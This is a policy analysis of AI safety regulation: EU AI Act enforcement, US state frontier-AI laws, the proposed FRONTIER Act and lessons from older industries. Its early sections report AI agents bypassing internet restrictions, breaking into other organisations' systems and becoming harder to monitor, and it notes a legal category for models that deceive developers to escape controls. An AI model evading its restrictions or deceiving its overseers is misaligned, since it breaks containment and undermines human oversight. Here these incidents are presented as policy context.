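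A pause may help a company's reputation by reassuring customers, and it also advertises how powerful the paused model is. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes one observer, Horowitz, who thinks that the labs raise alarms for good reasons but also have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". OpenAI was also trying to influence policy at the time, and a developer that looks reckless has less credibility when it advises on safety law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI had published in June.

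News agencies disagree about what caused the September pause, so its timing doesn't clearly separate these motives. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an event on September 20 inside an OpenAI training run. If that is right, the company was responding at least partly to something outsiders had not yet seen, as a conscientious company would. The Associated Press tied the pause to incidents over the summer involving US government websites, and reported that OpenAI paused training within hours of disclosing them. That account better fits concern for reputation or fear of officials.

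Both companies that paused did so after something had gone wrong, regardless of what they had pledged. Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February, but in August, after the incidents with its own models, it halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This pattern is somewhat reassuring where a first accident is survivable, but much less so for the biological and chemical weapons that safety frameworks are also meant to prevent.

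These are also only the episodes that became public. They would not include a company that quietly shelved a dangerous model or one that quietly released it. To learn whether conscience alone is enough, outsiders would need to find restraint that put a company at a disadvantage and that the company had not announced and had no legal reason to show. The accord may offer a small test of a commitment that companies did announce. If January 2027 passes without an incident in the news, outsiders could check which boards still hold the meeting that their companies said only that they aimed to hold.

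## What binding AI laws require and how they have been enforced

The companies that signed the White House accord already have legal duties in Europe and California, whether or not they meet the accord's deadlines. The European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. By early December 2026, regulators had sent dozens of formal questions and California had filed one major lawsuit, but no authority had announced a fine under a law written for frontier AI.

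### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model and attack it to find its flaws, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. The act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Releasing such a model under an open license does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

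The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, it cannot enforce them until August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. Until then, the Commission may be able to act on a company's newer models but not its older ones.

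The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so a small provider can be fined well over 3 percent of its turnover. The Commission can also inspect a model and restrict its access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the richest developers, restricted access is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

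### What signing the code changes

A company that signs the EU's code of practice can show that it meets these duties by adhering to the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this as bringing less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A company that refuses to sign must find another way to convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the duties.

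The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

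The code also seems to influence how officials read the act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The act's article on these providers requires evaluations and adversarial testing, but the detailed requirement for outside evaluators comes from the code. If the AI Office holds every company to that standard, Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign the code.

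### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

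Such a request is an early step in an investigation and does not mean that the provider has broken the law. The Commission can still fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says supervision was very cooperative before August and takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready.

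On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since then, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

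Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires. But she told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem for a law that relies on reports from companies, because a fine for failing to report an incident cannot deter a company that has not noticed it, though a duty to monitor its models might help.

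In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers similarly object that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use its full powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, also campaigns for strict rules.

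The Commission was still gathering information in late November. Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement has failed, since regulators normally ask questions before they impose penalties. The Commission has at least obtained answers that companies could have withheld from a voluntary scorecard, although the public has not seen them.

### Binding duties that legislators later changed

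Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due to begin in August 2026. A few days before then, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of the postponed duties requires certain organizations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. The delay suggests that the difficulty of repealing bad laws, which critics of binding rules often warn about, depends on who wants the change.

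The amendment, which came a little over two years after legislators passed the act, loosened some rules but made others stricter. Since December 2, 2026, the act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

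Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the US Justice Department both joined court challenges to it. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

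These cases show that a law can be changed after it is adopted, much as a company can withdraw a promise. However, Anthropic could rewrite its safety framework alone, while the EU needed a new law, with public debate and votes.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers that centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

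California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

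Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Such a fine will rarely deter a large developer by itself, so the law depends a good deal on publicity and on managers who want to obey it.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar design but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two laws do not.

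| Law | Who has the main duties | Enforcer | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with more duties for models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Two rounds of formal questions; no fine or order announced |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | One prominent accusation of a breach; no penalty announced |
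| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Main duties start January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | Audit duty starts January 1, 2028 |

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of violating the law. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, but it disputed the accusation because it read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

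The disagreement shows how much such a law depends on the company's drafting. SB 53 let the state enforce OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence. A court could now settle what that sentence means, which nobody could do when the framework was only a promise, but no court has yet had the chance.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first big case over frontier AI safety relies on older law. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its ongoing investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the release, Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including during testing. OpenAI replied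 that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and misled the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". OpenAI can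 contest these allegations in court.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the incident. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Other parts of the definition might apply, such as the part covering a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Even then, a suit under SB 53 would mostly concern whether OpenAI reported the incident and followed its own framework. A nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing itself was unreasonably dangerous.

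California's suit against OpenAI gives some support to people who think general law can handle new technology without detailed AI statutes, though it came only after the harm. It also supports the view that a promise can gain legal force before any legislature acts. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes part of the case as an accusation of deceptive safety claims. If a court accepts that theory, a company could face penalties for voluntary statements about its safety work, and some companies may respond by saying less.

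### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The frontier laws are too recent to show whether a legal duty changes conduct when breaches are hard to detect. New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have those tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

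For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The 95 percent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported results better than the usual warning level for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have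 chosen not to publish them.

A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller provided better evidence of actual breaches. The auditors examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

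If all 17 were real breaches, the department had detected about 6 percent of the breaches at the companies it reviewed. At that rate, the expected cost of a breach with a $1,500 fine was about $88, far less than the price of an audit. The expected cost was even lower for the many companies the department never reviewed.

Frontier laws avoid part of this problem because they cover a handful of famous companies, and anyone can check in minutes whether one of them has published a framework. But an outsider cannot easily check whether the company follows it, and the Commission's experience with unreported incidents suggests that detection is weak under these laws too. Local Law 144 also shows that a law that lets companies decide whether it covers them can leave even an energetic regulator unsure whom to investigate. SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue are crude, but they leave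 companies much less room to decide whether they are covered.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It developed from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published in June.

Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

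| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
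| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Keep a licensed verification organization that continuously assesses the company's safety measures |

Each violation of these duties could cost up to $1 million per day, so one that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The bill also treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, so a developer would have to report one like the Hugging Face attack even if nobody was hurt.

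The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

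Verifiers would apply a much less precise standard. They would judge whether a company's measures are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree widely about that, so verifiers would have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. The bill leaves minimum requirements for frameworks to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write them.

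### Three versions of preemption

The most disputed part of the bill is its preemption provision, which would override state laws. The sponsors have proposed three versions of this provision, and senators are discussing another.

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use and deployment of AI |
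| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for users and deployers, protection of minors, state purchasing rules |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws on those subjects that protect the public less than the bill | Those in the July version, and stricter state laws on the same subjects |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | Not yet published |

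In June, Lori Trahan's office (2026) said in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, objected that a federal "ceiling" would stop states from responding to new harms. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

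The sponsors narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks, according to Capitol Releases. The July version would still have preempted the three state laws on frontier safety, but it would have replaced them with duties mostly stricter than California's. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal law.

The July clause had a technical weakness, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, for instance as a violation of free speech, the ban on state laws could remain, with little to replace those laws. The commentary suggested that adding one sentence would fix this.

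In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

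A floor is easy to apply when two laws differ in one number. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15-day deadline. A floor is harder to apply when laws require different things, such as an audit of whether a company follows its framework and an assessment of whether the framework is good enough. Someone would have to decide which law protects the public more, and companies would probably ask the courts to decide.

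The Senate talks began under Republican control, with John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters account. The senators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have gone much further, proposing to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

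### How the White House opposed a bill in Utah

The Trump administration has also tried to block state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state rules such as Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws, and no court had settled the question by late November.

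A White House letter may have been enough to stop an AI safety bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee with no votes against it. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

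HB 286 may have failed for reasons other than the letter. But because the bill closely resembled the laws in California and New York, the letter is good evidence that the administration objected to the substance of state regulation as well as to a patchwork of different laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) similarly described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies even in a federal bill. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and plans to reintroduce his bill.

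### One national rule or many state rules

Technology companies argue that a single national rule would be cheaper and clearer. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on December 1 that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Schruers warned that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave states where compliance is difficult.

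CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

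The argument is fairly strong for laws on chatbots, hiring or age checks, which affect thousands of companies. It is much weaker for frontier safety, where the three state laws have similar designs and their main duties fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers. A developer could comply with all three laws' deadlines by meeting the strictest one everywhere.

State lawmakers reply that they act because Congress has not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government if states kept control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. That is a notable concession, since SB 53 and its counterparts address catastrophic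 risk. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would leave companies little reason to fear a patchwork of state laws.

Many on both sides would accept a national rule for frontier safety if it were strong enough, but they disagree about how strong it must be and whether states may exceed it. If the federal rule were a floor that states could exceed, companies would have to satisfy several authorities, but state attorneys general could still sue under state law if a lenient administration did not enforce the federal rule.

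The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if the current Congress does not pass it, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Any later version will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The duties in New York's law take effect on January 1.

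## Voluntary and binding rules in older industries

The laws on frontier AI are too recent for anyone to measure their effect. The chemical, car, nuclear power and aviation industries have much longer records. In the chemical industry, researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary program with those that stayed out.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In US polls, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

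In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified what procedures companies should set up but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

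King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory to which plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant, they estimated what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year and recorded how far its emissions were above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

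Members polluted more than similar firms when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. This was partly because the test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were fairly confident that the program had not sped up members' improvement, but cautious about saying that the program had slowed it.

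The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. Without this comparison, the trade association could have presented the industry-wide cut as proof that Responsible Care worked. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

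Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If firms that struggle to cut pollution are especially likely to join, the program will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, because it already has to do some of the work, but the New Jersey rules do not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits.

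In an earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several variants of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to that of comparable plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the published version also found that members did worse.

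### What outside certification added

The obvious remedy was to send in outsiders. In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that accredited auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. King, who had criticized the old system, cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the program, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

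Certification does not seem to have reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. This is probably because auditors certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals and checking progress, so a company could pass with a modest goal. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have the same weakness.

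Responsible Care had a better record on accidents, at least in its early years. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents among members than non-members between 1988 and 2001, but they found no such advantage in their own data for 1995 to 2010. Certification did not significantly change the accident rate either, a result Li, Khanna and Vidovic later confirmed with 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

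Li and colleagues suggest that safety measures are in each plant's own interest because an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If that is right, voluntary AI rules should work better against failures that hurt the developer than against those that hurt other people.

### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

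European carmakers made a promise that was much easier to check. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. That was 25 percent below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a page on the agreements. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same level by 2009.

The next table gives the averages in grams per kilometer, from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

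| Year | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 180.9 | 185.5 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 173.3 | 180.0 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 160.6 | 162.2 |
| 2008 | 153.4 | 154.7 | 152.6 |
| 2009 | 146.2 | 143.6 | 142.8 |
| Promised | 140 by 2008 | 140 by 2009 | 140 by 2009 |

All three associations missed their targets. The European makers did beat their intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and by 2008 they had made about 70 percent of the promised cut. That is a substantial reduction, but nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the promise.

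The promise applied to the association's combined fleet, so no single company had its own target. A maker of heavy cars could leave its share of the work to its rivals, who had little reason to take it on. The White House accord avoids this flaw because each company has to hire its own auditor and form its own team.

In 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and emissions then fell much faster. The European makers had cut their average by less than 2 grams a year between 2000 and 2007, but cut it by almost 5 grams in 2008 and 7 in 2009. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The Commission adds that the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars moved buyers towards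 smaller models in 2009. The threat of a law probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

### What the binding regulation achieved

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars and a target of 95 grams from 2020. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and charged for excess emissions from 2012. The 130-gram target applied to 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*.

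For ten years the manufacturers largely met the law's targets without achieving its purpose. Average emissions fell by 16 percent in laboratory tests between 2009 and 2019, but by less than 7 percent on the road, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). The auditors blame manufacturers for exploiting loopholes in the test. Cars emitted about 17 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2009, and around 38 percent more by 2018.

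The EU introduced a more realistic emissions test in 2017, and stricter targets applied from 2020. Real emissions from new cars then fell significantly, mainly because manufacturers sold many more electric cars. On-road emissions from cars with combustion engines still did not fall. Legislators had also softened the targets, for instance by letting each manufacturer leave its dirtiest 5 percent of cars out of its average in 2020.

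The binding law eventually achieved more than the promise had, but only after officials replaced the test and tightened the limit. If a law set a pass mark on a safety test for AI, developers would face a similar temptation to train their models to do well on that test without making them much safer in use. A regulator would also need to measure what models do after release, as the EU now does for cars. Since 2021, new cars there have carried meters that record their actual fuel consumption.

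### Why nuclear operators followed guidance

The strongest case for industry self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants.

INPO's teams include experienced staff from other power companies, who can recognize poor practice that an outsider might miss. They inspect a plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the other companies, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his or her peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. No statute makes INPO's advice binding, but ignoring it can raise a company's premiums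 and damage its chief executive's standing among peers.

INPO can also call on a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

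The evidence for that judgement is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. All the operators joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for concentrated industries in general. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Plants may have become safer because of INPO, the NRC or the operators' fear of another accident.

INPO's methods would be hard to copy in AI. When Rees studied INPO, regulation kept most power companies from competing with each other, so a company could let another's engineers inspect its plant without risking its customers. AI developers are direct rivals, and an inspector from a competitor could learn valuable secrets. Staff of an independent body could do the inspections instead, but their experience of building frontier models would be less recent.

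### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation has had binding safety rules and a powerful regulator for decades, but they still failed to stop a dangerous design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. It has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve much of the work. The industry had built a very good safety record while the FAA delegated work in this way.

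While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, neither the FAA's training report nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to force down the noses of two airliners, and the crashes killed 346 people.

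The FAA had the legal power to reject the design but depended on Boeing to describe it. After the deaths, Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees in December 2020, and the 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

European car regulators also rely on manufacturers' tests. A manufacturer must test at least one car in every 5,000 of each vehicle family, and national authorities must attend at least one test per manufacturer every three years. The European Court of Auditors found that in 2020 and 2021 the Dutch authority attended no tests, the Italian authority two and the German authority 79. The pandemic partly explains the gaps in attendance. None of the 81 attended tests revealed a problem, but the auditors still concluded that nobody could be sure the manufacturers' declared figures were correct.

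Any AI regulator will also have to delegate some checking, since developers have the models, the computers and most of the experts. The FAA's experience suggests the regulator should keep enough expertise to notice when a developer has changed something important. AI developers can change a model much faster than Boeing can change an airliner, so the regulator would have to recheck the model after each significant update.

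### Evidence from other voluntary programs

Studies of other environmental programs give mixed results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reviewed them in an early draft of their paper on certification. The most disputed case is the 33/50 Program, under which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies in the 1990s to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Several studies concluded that the program reduced participants' pollution, while others, including two by Vidovic and Khanna, found no such effect. Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes program performed no better than those that did not.

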